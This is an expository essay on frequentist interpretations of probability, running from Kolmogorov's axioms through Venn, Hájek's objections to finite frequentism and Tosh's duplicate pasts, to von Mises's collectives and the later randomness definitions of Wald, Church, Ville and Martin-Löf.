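# Probability as the limit of relative frequencies, and why no finite experiment reaches it

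## What a definition of probability has to explain

Frequentism is the view that a probability is a relative frequency, the number of trials with a given outcome divided by the total number of trials. If a coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses, the relative frequency of heads is 0.52. Finite frequentists identify the probability of heads with the frequency in the tosses actually made. Hypothetical frequentists identify it with the limiting frequency, the value that the frequency would approach if the tossing went on forever. The mathematician Richard von Mises gave the limit version its best-known form in the early twentieth century, and it remains popular among physicists. An obvious difficulty with it is that every real series of tosses ends, and any finite run of heads and tails could be the start of an endless series with any limiting frequency.

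Whether that awkwardness is a reason to reject the definition depends on what we want a definition of probability to do. Mathematicians have not settled that question, although they have settled others about probability.

### Kolmogorov's axioms

The standard rules come from Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), the English version of a German monograph of 1933. Begin with a set Ω of all the possible outcomes; for one throw of a die it is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a set of outcomes, so that "even" is {2, 4, 6}. A function P then gives each event a number, subject to three rules:

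1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A. No probability is negative.
2. P(Ω) = 1. The event that some outcome or other occurs has probability 1.
3. P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no outcome in common. The probability that one or the other of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

Problems with infinitely many events require a stronger form of the third rule, called countable additivity. If no two events in an infinite list A₁, A₂, A₃, … can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs must equal the infinite sum P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …. Not everyone accepts this extension, and Kolmogorov himself described the restriction to models that satisfy it as arbitrary.

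If each face of a die has probability 1/6, the rules of probability give P(even) = 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. But the rules don't determine the 1/6. They only require that the six numbers be non-negative and add up to 1. Assigning 1/2 to face 1 and 1/10 to each of the other five faces also satisfies them, and P(even) is then 3/10.

The axioms leave open both the numbers assigned to events and what those numbers measure. Suppose we cut a 2-kilogram iron rod into six pieces, label them 1 to 6, and let P(A) be the mass of the pieces in A divided by 2 kilograms. No piece has negative mass, all the pieces together make up the fraction 1, and the mass of two separate groups of pieces together is the sum of their masses. All three axioms therefore hold, as does every theorem that follows from them, though nothing here is random or uncertain. If piece 1 weighs 1 kilogram and the others weigh 200 grams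 each, "P(even) = 3/10" means that the even-numbered pieces make up three tenths of the rod's mass. Lengths, areas and volumes serve equally well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, but nobody takes them for probabilities, because they do not serve the purposes for which we use the concept of probability. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, the philosopher Reichenbach made the same point by distinguishing a formal conception of the calculus, in which P has no meaning beyond the axioms, from a material one, in which somebody gives P a meaning and then shows that the axioms are true. Requiring the axioms to be true rules out some meanings of P but leaves more than one.

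In a 1939 letter, Kolmogorov agreed that the axioms should come with an analysis of their real meaning. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) reproduces the letter and describes his philosophy as frequentist. His book gives the matter only two pages. Suppose we repeat certain conditions n times and an event A occurs m times. Kolmogorov wrote that if n is large, one can be "practically certain" that m/n differs very slightly from P(A). The ratio m/n is never negative, it is 1 for an event that occurs every time, and the counts for two incompatible events add. It is therefore natural to lay down the same rules for P.

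This is a persuasive account of where the axioms come from, but it is not yet a definition of probability as frequency. In it, P(A) and m/n are different quantities that are usually close together. He also leaves the phrase "practically certain" unexplained, and it looks very much like another probability.

### What it is for a frequency to have a limit

Hypothetical frequentists replace "lies close to" with an exact notion. Write rₙ for the relative frequency of heads in the first n tosses. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, a recent defence of frequentism, spells out the definition of a limit in full. The frequencies rₙ have the limit p when

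for every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for all n > N, |rₙ − p| < ε.

The relative frequency has limit p if, for any positive tolerance ε, however small, there is some trial number N after which the frequency is within ε of p at every trial.

In the sequence HTHTHT..., which alternates forever, the relative frequencies of heads are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, and so on. After an even number of tosses, the frequency is exactly 1/2. After an odd number n, heads outnumber tails by one, so the frequency is (n + 1)/(2n), which exceeds 1/2 by 1/(2n). For a tolerance of 0.01, N = 50 is enough, because the frequency at toss 51 is 26/51, or about 0.5098, and every later frequency is closer to 1/2. A tolerance of 0.001 needs N = 500. In general, any N of at least 1/(2ε) works for a tolerance of ε. A suitable N therefore exists for every tolerance, so the limiting frequency is 1/2.

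The order of the quantifiers matters because it lets N depend on ε. In this example it must, since the frequency is still slightly too high at every odd toss, and so no single N works for every tolerance. Some sequences have no limiting frequency. Suppose one head is followed by two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The frequency of heads keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3, so whatever p we choose, no N works for a small enough tolerance.

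The proof for the alternating sequence relied on the rule by which the sequence continues. The six tosses HTHTHT by themselves have a relative frequency of 1/2 but no limiting frequency, and nobody has such a rule for a real coin.

A sequence this predictable may also seem to have nothing to do with probability. Reichenbach still admitted it, because he required only that the frequency in a probability sequence have a limit, whereas von Mises also required his infinite sequences, which he called collectives, to be disordered.

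### Credence and chance

So far "probability" has meant something about coins and dice, but it can also mean how confident a person is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a coin biased to land heads 30% of the time. The chance of heads is 0.3, whatever anyone believes. A person who doesn't know about the bias may well be as confident of heads as of tails, in which case her credence in heads, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5. She has made no mistake in reasoning, even though her credence differs from the chance.

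The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) warns against equating the distinction between chance and credence with the distinction between objective and subjective. Some philosophers hold that a person's evidence determines what her credences ought to be, perhaps down to a single number. On that view, a credence can be judged by an objective standard, but it is still a state of a believer and not a feature of the coin.

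Three accounts of probability matter most for what follows. Frequentists hold that a probability is either the relative frequency of an outcome within a reference class, which is the set of trials or cases in which the outcome is counted, or the limit of that frequency in an endless series of such trials. Subjectivists hold that it is the credence of a suitably rational person. Propensity theorists hold that it is a physical tendency of a set-up, such as a coin and the device that tosses it, to produce an outcome.

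These three accounts answer slightly different questions. Frequentists and propensity theorists disagree about what chance is. A subjectivist may use credences to describe people's beliefs and still want one of the other two accounts for radioactive atoms, or may insist that credences are the only kind of probability.

### Frequentist statistics is something else

The word "frequentist" also refers to a family of statistical methods, including significance tests and confidence intervals. People often mistake arguments about these methods for arguments about the meaning of probability.

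In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, the statistician Neyman (1977) distinguished between the two subjects in his title. He jokingly credited the discovery behind both to the first crook who loaded a die, who must have noticed that its faces come up with persistent frequencies, which are as much a property of the die as its weight. He then described three steps. The first is to establish by observation that certain frequencies are apparently stable. The second, which belongs to probability theory, is to guess at a chance mechanism that would produce them and check the guess. The third, which belongs to statistics, is to work out rules for acting on observations so as to succeed as often as possible.

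The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of such a rule. A student says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. An experimenter prepares five cups, tossing a fair coin to decide the order in each, and will reject the hypothesis that she is merely guessing only if she gets all five right. A guesser does that with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so if many experimenters applied the rule, they would wrongly credit about 3% of guessers with the ability. This 3% is an error rate of the rule, not the probability that this student is guessing. She either is guessing or is not, so the hypothesis has no frequency of being true. It would have one only if universes were, in the philosopher C. S. Peirce's phrase, "as plenty as blackberries". Mayo and Spanos (2011), who quote Peirce in *Error Statistics*, define frequentist statistics by this concern with how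 often a method errs. In their view, using probabilities that are frequencies is not enough to make a method frequentist.

A person can therefore accept the methods without the theory of meaning. A propensity theorist may read the 1/2 as the coin's tendency on each toss and run exactly the same test, because the test requires only that the outcomes have probabilities and that the error rate be low. Some statisticians use the models without committing to the theory. For example, *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020), which proposes a reinterpretation of frequentist probability, treats such models as idealisations that are not really true of the world.

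Someone who thinks that probabilities are frequencies can also use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, on which the rival school of Bayesian statistics relies. Suppose that one student in three really has the talent, and that a talented student gets each cup right with probability 3/4. Of 3,072 students, 1,024 are then talented, and on average 243 of them will get all five cups right, as will 64 of the 2,048 guessers. So about four in five of the 307 who pass have the talent. Bayesians would apply the theorem here even if the "one in three" were only a credence, but every number in the calculation can equally be a frequency in a population. Someone who thinks that probabilities are frequencies cannot, however, attach a probability to a hypothesis that belongs to no population.

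### The tests of an account

Most discussions of how to judge a definition of probability start from three requirements that the philosopher Wesley Salmon set out in 1966. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts and expands them.

A definition of probability should make the axioms of the probability calculus true when P is given the meaning it proposes. Van Fraassen argues that relative frequency can fail this test. He imagines an endless series of shots at a target, with bullets the size of points, where the probability of hitting a region is its share of the target's area. The points that the bullets actually hit form a countable set, and each has area zero, so by countable additivity the set has probability 0. Yet every bullet hits the set, so the relative frequency of hitting it is 1. He concludes that in such a case one cannot consistently claim that all probabilities are relative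 frequencies. The example is very idealised, and a frequentist might answer it by denying that so peculiar a region has a probability, or by giving up countable additivity. Neither reply is absurd, since Kolmogorov's axioms are only one of several systems.

An account should also let us find out the values of probabilities, at least in principle. Frequentists seem to start with an advantage here. Vervoort stresses that scientists check a probability experimentally by measuring a relative frequency, even when the predicted number came from quantum theory. But the frequency they measure is finite, and claiming that the probability is itself a frequency, finite or otherwise, is a further step.

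A definition of probability should fit the cases in which science uses probability, from the decay of a radium atom to the inheritance of traits. It should explain why more probable events generally happen more often. It should also allow values between 0 and 1. The function that assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one satisfies the axioms, but it is useless as an account of probability because it allows no values in between.

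Finally, an account should explain why probability is a guide to belief and action. The iron rod passes the tests of obeying the calculus and of letting us find out the values, for anyone with a pair of scales can determine its mass fractions, but they are no guide to what to expect. Chances are. The philosopher David Lewis stated the connection in 1980 as the Principal Principle, which in simplified form reads

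C(A | ch(A) = x) = x,

where C is a rational person's initial credence and ch(A) is the chance of A. On the supposition that the chance of heads is 0.3, one's credence in heads should be 0.3. The principle excepts people with evidence that bears on the outcome by some other route, such as someone who already knows how the coin landed. For everyone else it seems close to undeniable, and yet it is not obvious why it should hold if chances are frequencies. A frequentist has to say why the proportion of heads among other tosses, most of which may never take place, should settle how confident anyone ought to be about the next one.

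## Probability as the frequency in an actual, finite class

Hájek (1996), in *“Mises Redux” — Redux*, defined finite frequentism exactly in order to attack it. If a finite reference class has n members, and k of them have attribute A, then the probability of A in that class is

P(A) = k/n.

Only actual members of the class count toward the probability. If a coin is tossed only 1,000 times in its whole existence and lands heads 520 times, then 0.52 is its probability of heads, not an estimate of some other quantity.

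### The case for counting

Fractions of this kind satisfy the axioms, for the reasons Kolmogorov gave when he compared P(A) with m/n. They even satisfy countable additivity, because only finitely many incompatible attributes can have members in a finite class, so all the other terms of the infinite sum are zero.

The definition also doesn't require infinite sequences, hypothetical trials or hidden tendencies. One finds a probability by counting. In *Finite Frequentism in a Big World* (2014), a rare defence of the view, Tosh finds it unsurprising that many scientists talk as if probability and relative frequency were the same, since they so often measure one by measuring the other.

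Before counting, someone has to decide when the class is complete. If it contains every toss the coin will ever get, nobody knows the probability until the last toss. If it contains only the tosses so far, the probability changes as the tossing goes on.

### Venn's proportions

The idea goes back to the Cambridge logician John Venn. His target was Laplace, who had explained the steady proportions in nature as the development of underlying probabilities. Venn, in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, answered with the example of births, among which there were about 106 boys for every 100 girls. The probability, he wrote, "is nothing but that proportion", and to cite it as the cause of the figures is to state the figures twice. (As a fraction of all births, it is 106/206, or about 0.515 for a boy.)

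Venn had a further reason for starting from frequencies. He asked what people mean when they say that heads and tails are equally likely. They may mean that they expect the two equally, but then one can ask what justifies the expectation. Or they may mean that the two occur equally often. The coin's symmetry does not guarantee equal frequencies, since a person who always starts with the same side up might get more of one face over a very long series. Venn argued that if we rule out such tosses as unfair, we are requiring in advance the frequencies we claimed to deduce.

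He was only partly a finite frequentist. He officially defined probability as the proportion "in the long run", where the run never stops and the proportion approaches a limit, but he doubted that most real series have one. The average length of life in England, for example, had risen over the centuries and might rise or fall again, so statistics collected over too long a period could be worse than a smaller set. For calculation, he therefore replaced the actual series with an imaginary one whose proportions stay fixed, whereas a strict finite frequentist accepts whatever fraction the actual series contains.

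### Hájek's objections

Hájek gave fifteen arguments against this position, which he judged "about as close to being refuted as a serious philosophical position ever gets". One of the best known concerns a coin that somebody tosses once and then destroys. Three claims about it cannot all be true:

1. The probability of heads is the relative frequency of heads among the coin's actual tosses.
2. There is only one toss, so that frequency is either 0 or 1.
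3. The probability of heads on that toss was 1/2.

The second claim is arithmetic, so a finite frequentist must either give up the third or revise the first by putting the toss in a larger class, such as the tosses of all similar coins. Giving up the third would be hard to accept, because many events seem to happen only once. Hájek mentions horse races, presidential elections and wars. We do not normally take such an event to have had a probability of 0 or 1 merely because it happened only once.

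More tosses don't remove the difficulty. If a coin is tossed 1,001 times in total, heads cannot come up exactly half the time, so on this view the coin cannot be fair, whatever its shape and however it is tossed. The argument assumes that a coin's fairness does not depend on whether it is tossed an odd number of times, which is hard to deny. A finite frequentist could reply that "fair" only means "close to 1/2". That is reasonable for 1,001 tosses, since 500/1,001 is very close, but not for three, where the nearest possible frequencies are 1/3 and 2/3.

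Finite frequentism also has trouble with an even number of tosses. By the ordinary calculation, a fair coin tossed 1,000 times has only about a 2.5% probability of landing heads exactly 500 times. When it doesn't, we would normally say that the coin was fair and the tosses came out slightly uneven. Hájek objects that finite frequentists cannot say this, because on their view the probability of heads is 1/2 only if exactly half the tosses land heads.

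The frequency k/n is a ratio of whole numbers, so it can never equal an irrational number. Yet some probabilities in quantum theory are irrational. Physicists can prepare an electron so that a measurement of its spin along a vertical axis is certain to give "up". If they instead measure along an axis tilted by 45 degrees, the probability of "up" is (2 + √2)/4, which is irrational and roughly 0.8536.

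This objection does not clearly refute finite frequentism. Tosh points out that fractions come as close as we like to any irrational number, so the experimental success of quantum theory is weak evidence that the exact values are irrational. Still, the theory's probability changes smoothly as the axis turns, while a class of n members allows only n + 1 different values. A finite frequentist has to treat the smooth law as an approximation to one that changes in steps, without any physical reason for doing so.

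The objection that seems to me​​​​ 

hardest to answer concerns evidence. A frequency of 0.52 in 1,000 tosses is good evidence that the probability of heads is near 0.52. But good evidence can mislead, and a fair coin can land heads 600 times. Nothing can be misleading evidence about itself, so the frequency and the probability must be two things. Hájek adds that we use chances to explain the results of trials. If the chance of heads simply is the proportion of heads, then citing it to explain that proportion explains nothing.

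### One man, several death rates

A finite frequentist who puts a single case into a larger class must choose the class. Venn illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary John Smith, aged 30, who lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of his age survive another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. All three frequencies can be correct, and John Smith belongs to all three classes. Philosophers call the question of which frequency gives his probability of survival the reference class problem.

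When one class lies inside another, Venn recommended using the narrower one, provided that it is large enough to give stable figures. He admitted that this condition is a practical one. Every detail of John Smith's life might bear on his survival, and a class defined by all of them would contain only John Smith, so its frequency of survival would be 0 or 1.

The advice fails altogether when the classes merely overlap. Venn imagined that a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English visitors and benefits nine in ten consumptives, and asked whether a consumptive Englishman should go. Suppose there are 1,000 English visitors and 1,000 consumptive visitors, with 100 people in both groups. Those 100 could be the consumptives whom the stay did not benefit, or they could be the English visitors whom it did not harm. Both cases fit the statistics, so the statistics do not determine what happens to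 consumptive Englishmen.

Venn thought that an insurer could use either table without loss, so long as clients of each kind kept arriving in the usual proportions. Those proportions would soon change, because consumptive Englishmen would learn which description of themselves got them the lower premium. It would be sensible to collect separate figures for them, but the insurer would then have to ask again which class was the right one.

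Finite frequentists can avoid the reference class problem by assigning probabilities only to classes, never to individuals. Men of 30 then have one survival rate and cancer patients another, but John Smith, who belongs to both classes, has no probability of surviving. This is consistent, but it does not answer the question he cares about. Rival accounts also have trouble with individual cases. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating an individual's probability as a credence leaves open which objective facts should constrain it. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, purely statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions made together, but cannot solve it for one individual. The problem is still worse for finite frequentists, because for them the choice of class determines what the probability is,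 not just how to estimate it.

### Duplicate pasts

Tosh proposes that two things belong to the same class if and only if their pasts are qualitatively identical, meaning alike in every detail. A thing's past at a given moment is its past light cone, the region of space and time from which light or anything slower could have reached it by then. He applies this rule only to chances that remain even for someone who knows the whole past and all the laws of physics, such as the chance that a radium nucleus will decay within the hour. If 100 nuclei, including the one in question, have identical pasts and 12 of them decay within the hour, its chance of decaying is 0.12.

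The rule uses this class because a broader one would mix in nuclei with different histories, and no feature of the past could mark out a narrower one. It also gives the right result when the past and the laws together guarantee an outcome, since every counterpart then has that outcome and the frequency is 1.

But any chance other than 0 or 1 now requires at least one perfect duplicate of everything in the thing's past. Tosh replies that the universe may be far larger than the part we can survey, and that nothing we have observed rules out duplicates elsewhere. Relativity supports his reply, because a past light cone covers only part of the universe, so two of them can lie far apart without overlapping. In the cosmological models he cites, the past light cones of all the points we can observe overlap, so the observable region is a poor place to look for duplicates. His argument shows that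 duplicates are possible, but gives no evidence that they exist.

If a coin has counterparts elsewhere, several of Hájek's objections lose their force. A coin tossed only once can have a chance of 1/2, because its counterparts are tossed too. A fair coin can also land heads 1,000 times in a row. Each toss has a different past, which includes all the earlier tosses, and so belongs to a different class. About half the members of each class may land heads even though this coin always does. The coin's record is then evidence about the chance, not the chance itself, so using the chance to explain the record is no longer circular.

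Tosh can also explain why chances should guide belief. Suppose a woman learns that 15% of her counterparts will live to 100. She is one of them, but since their pasts match hers exactly, she cannot tell which one she is from anything she has seen or remembers. It seems reasonable for her to be 15% confident that she will reach 100, as the Principal Principle requires. This step assumes a principle of indifference, on which she should think herself equally likely to be any of them. Tosh finds this intuition very strong, and it is more plausible here than for John Smith, who knows much about himself that distinguishes him from other men of 30.

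The costs are considerable:

- Irrational chances remain impossible, and a class with an odd number of members still cannot give exactly 1/2.
- Finely graded chances need enormous classes. A chance of 46.347% requires at least 100,000 duplicate pasts.
- In a universe containing a single radium nucleus, its chance of decaying could only be 0 or 1. Tosh accepts this as a real cost.
- If a thing has infinitely many counterparts, its chances are undefined except where all of them, or none, have the attribute. The universe must be very large, but not so large as to contain infinitely many copies.

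The finite-class view also has to explain why a coin's chance of heads should stay near 1/2 from one toss to the next, when each toss belongs to a new class scattered across the universe. Tosh suggests that laws of nature might constrain the statistics of whole classes, but he concedes that such laws would be radically non-local, since they would link events too far apart to influence one another.

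Tosh declines to use the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as a source of copies because the number of worlds depends partly on how one divides them. Simon Saunders has since tried to overcome this difficulty with his own finite frequentism about quantum states.

The definition Tosh defends also loses the advantage that made counting attractive, which was that probabilities could be observed directly. Nobody can count duplicate pasts, so he has to argue indirectly, from the records of ordinary experiments, that we could know anything about their frequencies.

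### Why frequentists turned to infinite sequences

Most frequentists avoid these problems by letting the sequence of trials go on forever. Fractions can approach an irrational limit, as 8/10, 85/100, 853/1,000 and so on approach the value for the tilted electron. An endless sequence has neither an odd nor an even number of trials, so the limit can always be exactly 1/2. A fair coin can land heads on 520 of its first 1,000 tosses, or on all 1,000, because no finite set of initial tosses affects the limit.

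## Von Mises's infinite sequences

From 1919 onward, von Mises built a theory of probability on collectives, which are infinite, disordered sequences. The sequence HTHTHT... is too predictable to be a collective.

Von Mises meant probability theory to be a science of observable things, much as mechanics is the science of motion. In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he said its subject was mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or the occurrence of some attribute in a large population.

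### Two facts and two axioms

Von Mises started from two facts that he thought experience had confirmed well. When people throw dice, record deaths for an insurance company or track particles moving in a fluid, the relative frequency of each result varies less and less as the observations accumulate. And no gambler has found a system for choosing when to bet that beats the casino in the long run. He compared this to the failure of every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine, which physicists had turned into a law of nature.

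Each fact became an axiom. A collective is an infinite sequence of outcomes such that:

1. The relative frequency of every attribute A has a limit. This limit is P(A), the probability of A in that collective.
2. A has the same limiting frequency in every infinite subsequence that a place selection picks out.

A place selection is a rule that decides, trial by trial, which trials to keep. It may use the number of the trial and the outcomes of all earlier trials, but not the outcome of the trial itself or of any later one. Formally, it is a list of functions sₙ(x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁), where xᵢ is the outcome of trial i. We keep trial n if sₙ equals 1 and discard it if sₙ equals 0. "Keep every toss whose number is prime" and "keep every toss that follows nine heads in a row" are place selections. "Keep every toss that lands heads" is not a place selection, because it uses the outcome of the toss it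 is deciding whether to keep.

The original version of the second axiom, which *Roots of Randomness* reproduces in a detailed defence of the theory, also covers trials with more than two outcomes. For two incompatible attributes A and B, such as throwing a 1 and throwing a 2, we delete every trial that gave neither and apply a place selection to the rest. The limiting frequencies P′ in the resulting sequence must satisfy P′(A)/P′(B) = P(A)/P(B), provided P(B) is not zero. For a coin there is nothing to delete, so the two versions agree.

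The sequence HTHTHT... satisfies the first axiom but not the second. If we keep only the even-numbered tosses, we get TTT..., in which the frequency of heads is 0. A gambler who bet a dollar on tails, at even odds, on each even-numbered toss would never lose, and after 1,000 tosses she would be 500 dollars ahead. In a collective where heads has probability 1/2, she would win about half her bets with the same system, and her average gain per bet would tend to zero.

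### What the second axiom is for

Von Mises needed the axiom both to exclude silly sequences and to derive the ordinary rules for calculating probabilities, starting with the rule that if heads has probability p, two heads in a row have probability p².

We can group the tosses of a collective into pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on). The odd-numbered tosses form a place selection, so in the limit a fraction p of the pairs begin with heads, where p is the limiting frequency of heads. The even-numbered tosses that come just after a head form another place selection, so in the limit a fraction p of them are also heads. The limiting frequency of the pair HH is therefore p × p. In HTHTHT..., which is not a collective, every pair is HT, so HH has frequency 0 rather than the 1/4 that p × p gives when p = 1/2.

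*Roots of Randomness* reverses this argument. Anyone who treats probabilities as limiting frequencies and multiplies them for successive tosses has already assumed that the selections used in the proof leave those frequencies unchanged. So a frequentist cannot simply drop collectives and keep the calculations.

Von Mises's favourite example was a set of three games, won by whoever wins more of them. If a player wins each game with probability p and all three are always played, she wins a set with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.648 when p is 0.6. But real players stop as soon as someone has won two games, so the second set may begin with the third game played instead of the fourth. Everyone expects the probability to remain 0.648. Von Mises thought a mathematical theory ought to prove this, and place selections make the proof possible because where a set begins depends only on games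 already played.

He added that no rival approach could handle the problem, which is too strong. Kolmogorov's theory gives the same answer if one assumes that the games are independent. The second axiom serves the same purpose as that assumption, but is stated as a fact about frequencies.

### No probability for a single event

Von Mises's slogan was "first the collective, then the probability". Broad (1937), reviewing the theory, explained that "probability" in von Mises's sense has a meaning only in reference to a collective. A single event has no limiting frequency, so it has no probability. On this view, a coin tossed once and then destroyed has no probability of heads, whereas for a finite frequentist that probability is 0 or 1.

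The same goes for a person's death. We can loosely call any of the rates for Venn's John Smith his probability of surviving, but for von Mises each rate strictly belongs to a collective, and no fact about John Smith himself makes one rate right and the others wrong.

Von Mises knew that people use the word "probability" more broadly than his theory allows. He refused, for example, to apply the theory to the question of how probable it is that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth. He pointed out that physicists give "energy" an exact meaning that does not fit everything people call energy, and that nobody considers this a fault in physics. The comparison is only partly fair, because the physicists' definition covers the uses of "energy" that matter most to engineers, whereas his theory excludes single events, and people often want a probability precisely because they face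 one decision about one event.

Von Mises also wrote that the probability of throwing a six is a physical property of the die, like its weight. That sounds like a claim about a single die, but he did not include it in his definition.

### Do collectives exist?

Critics soon argued that the second axiom contradicts itself. Suppose a sequence begins HTTHH, so that heads come at tosses 1, 4, 5 and so on. These numbers form a set, just as the primes do. The rule "keep the tosses whose numbers are in this set" depends only on each toss's number, not its outcome, yet it keeps all the heads and none of the tails. If every rule of this form counts as a place selection, no sequence with a limiting frequency strictly between 0 and 1 can be a collective.

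Von Mises rejected this objection because nobody could write down the list 1, 4, 5, ... without first looking at the outcomes, which a place selection must not do. According to *Roots of Randomness*, the two sides disagreed about mathematics itself. His critics thought of an infinite sequence as a finished object, with the positions of its heads already there to be used, while he thought of a collective as more like the record of a die that people are still throwing.

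This explains what he meant, but it does not specify which rules are admissible. In 1937 Abraham Wald showed that mathematicians can do without a general answer. A set of rules is countable if its members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Wald proved that, for any countable set of rules and any p between 0 and 1, there are as many sequences with limiting frequency p that pass all those rules as there are real numbers.

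Bienvenu and Shen (2018), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, explain the idea of his construction, which is easy to carry out for two rules and p = 1/2. Let one rule keep the even-numbered tosses and the other keep each toss that follows a head. Before every toss we know whether neither rule will keep it, only the even-number rule, only the after-a-head rule, or both. That sorts the tosses into four groups, and we let the outcomes within each group alternate, starting with heads:

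- Toss 1 is odd and follows nothing, so neither rule keeps it. It is the first in its group: H.
- Toss 2 is even and follows a head, so both rules keep it. It is the first in its group: H.
- Toss 3 is odd and follows a head, so only the after-a-head rule keeps it. Again it is the first in its group: H.
- Toss 4 is even and follows a head, so it is the second toss that both rules keep: T.

Continuing in this way gives HHHTTHTT, which then repeats forever. Half of all the tosses are heads, as are half of the even-numbered tosses and half of those that follow a head. A third rule, "keep every eighth toss", would still expose the pattern, because it selects only tails. Adding that rule to the list doubles the number of groups and produces a different sequence. Wald handled an endless list of rules by introducing them one at a time, each late enough that it could not disturb the frequencies.

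Von Mises was satisfied with this because a particular problem needs only a few place selections, and one can assume a collective that passes those without contradiction. *Roots of Randomness* argues that this is enough for calculation but does not explain why the calculations work. How a real coin lands does not depend on which problem someone later chooses to solve, so it seems that its tosses should pass the selections for all of them.

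### Church's computable rules

In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, the logician Alonzo Church described a collective as a sequence of trials whose possible outcomes have definite probabilities "but otherwise appear entirely at random". Vitányi's *Randomness* quotes Church's complaint that von Mises's wording was "too inexact in form" for a mathematical theory. Church wanted a single definition, and in 1940 he proposed admitting exactly the computable place selections, those that a computer program could carry out by reading the outcomes so far and deciding whether to keep or skip the next one.

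Every program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many programs, and so Wald's theorem guarantees that suitable sequences exist. A fair coin tossed forever would produce one with probability 1.

So no program can generate a random sequence in Church's sense, unless the sequence's limiting frequency is 0 or 1. If a program could predict each toss, another could use it to keep only the heads. Weaker definitions do allow a program to generate a random sequence. Reichenbach, Karl Popper and others had considered only rules that look for a fixed pattern in the tosses just before, such as "keep each toss that follows HTH". A completely predictable sequence can pass the test for every rule of this kind. One example is the sequence made by writing out every finite string of heads and tails in order: H, T, HH, HT, TH, TT, HHH and so on.

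Church's class is natural, but it leaves out some selections that von Mises needed. Suppose we toss two coins together and ask how often both land heads. The calculation requires the first coin to have the same frequency of heads on the tosses where the second lands heads as it has overall. "Keep the toss if the other coin shows heads" is a valid way to choose when to bet, but no program computes it. *Roots of Randomness* concludes that the test for a selection is whether the process that makes it is physically independent of the coin, and that computable rules are only one case of this.

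### Ville's sequence

In the repeating sequence HHHTTHTT, tails never take the lead. Each of the four groups starts with heads and then alternates, so no group ever contains more tails than heads, and neither does the whole. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that this can happen however many rules we list. For any countable set of place selections, some sequence passes them all with a limiting frequency of 1/2, although at every point it has had at least as many heads as tails. Its frequency of heads approaches 1/2 only from above. (Bienvenu and Shen point out that Wald's construction already yields such sequences, though Ville did not mention it.)

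If a fair coin is tossed endlessly, the probability that tails never lead is zero. For the first 2m tosses, the probability is the number of ways of choosing m things from 2m, divided by 2²ᵐ, which is about 0.08 for 100 tosses and about 0.008 for 10,000.

Ville also described a gambler who could exploit the sequence. She starts with one dollar, may stake any part of what she has on either outcome at even odds, and may never go into debt. If m(x) is her capital after a series of outcomes x, then fair odds require that

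m(x) = [m(xH) + m(xT)]/2,

where xH and xT are the same series with one more head or one more tail. Ville called such a betting strategy a martingale, and he counted it as successful if her capital grows beyond every bound.

Her strategy depends on the lead, which is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. If the lead eventually stays above any number we name, she bets a dollar on heads every time. Her capital is always one dollar plus the lead, so she never goes broke and her capital grows without limit. Otherwise, from some toss onward, the lead keeps returning to a lowest level and never goes below it. Whenever the lead is at that level, the next toss must be heads, so she bets everything on heads. In HHHTTHTT... this happens after every eighth toss, and she doubles her money each time.

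She does not need to know in advance what the lowest level is or from which toss it holds. There are only countably many combinations of the two, so she can divide her dollar among the strategies for all of them, giving half to one, a quarter to the next and so on. No strategy can lose more than its share, and the money in one of them grows without limit.

A sequence that is random in Church's sense cannot have a lead that keeps returning to a lowest level, because "keep each toss made at that level" is a computable selection that picks out only heads. The lead must therefore grow beyond every bound, so the plain one-dollar bet wins unlimited money. The second axiom does not rule this out because it concerns only frequencies, and the lead can grow while the frequency approaches 1/2. If heads are 1,000 ahead after a million tosses, their frequency is 0.5005, close to 1/2, but the gambler has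 won 1,000 dollars. Von Mises had assumed that a system could win unlimited money only by finding trials with a different frequency, and Ville showed that he was wrong.

### Martin-Löf's tests

In 1966 the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf replaced rules for choosing trials with statistical tests of the whole sequence. For a fair coin, a test is a program that lists finite strings of heads and tails for each whole number k. The probability that a sequence of tosses begins with one of the strings listed for k must be at most 1/2ᵏ. A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it begins with one of the strings listed for k. It is random in Martin-Löf's sense if it fails no test.

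The sequence HTHTHT... fails a very simple test. For each k, the test lists the openings in which the first k even-numbered tosses are all tails, which have a total probability of exactly 1/2ᵏ. Ville's sequences fail another test. For each k, this one uses enough tosses that the probability of tails never leading is below 1/2ᵏ, and lists the openings of that length in which tails never lead. For k = 3, 100 tosses are enough, because the probability is then about 0.08, which is less than 1/8. Every sequence in which tails never lead begins with a listed opening for every k, so it fails the test.

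There are only countably many tests, and an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses fails each one with probability 0, so it passes them all with probability 1. Martin-Löf's definition therefore excludes Ville's sequences without excluding every sequence.

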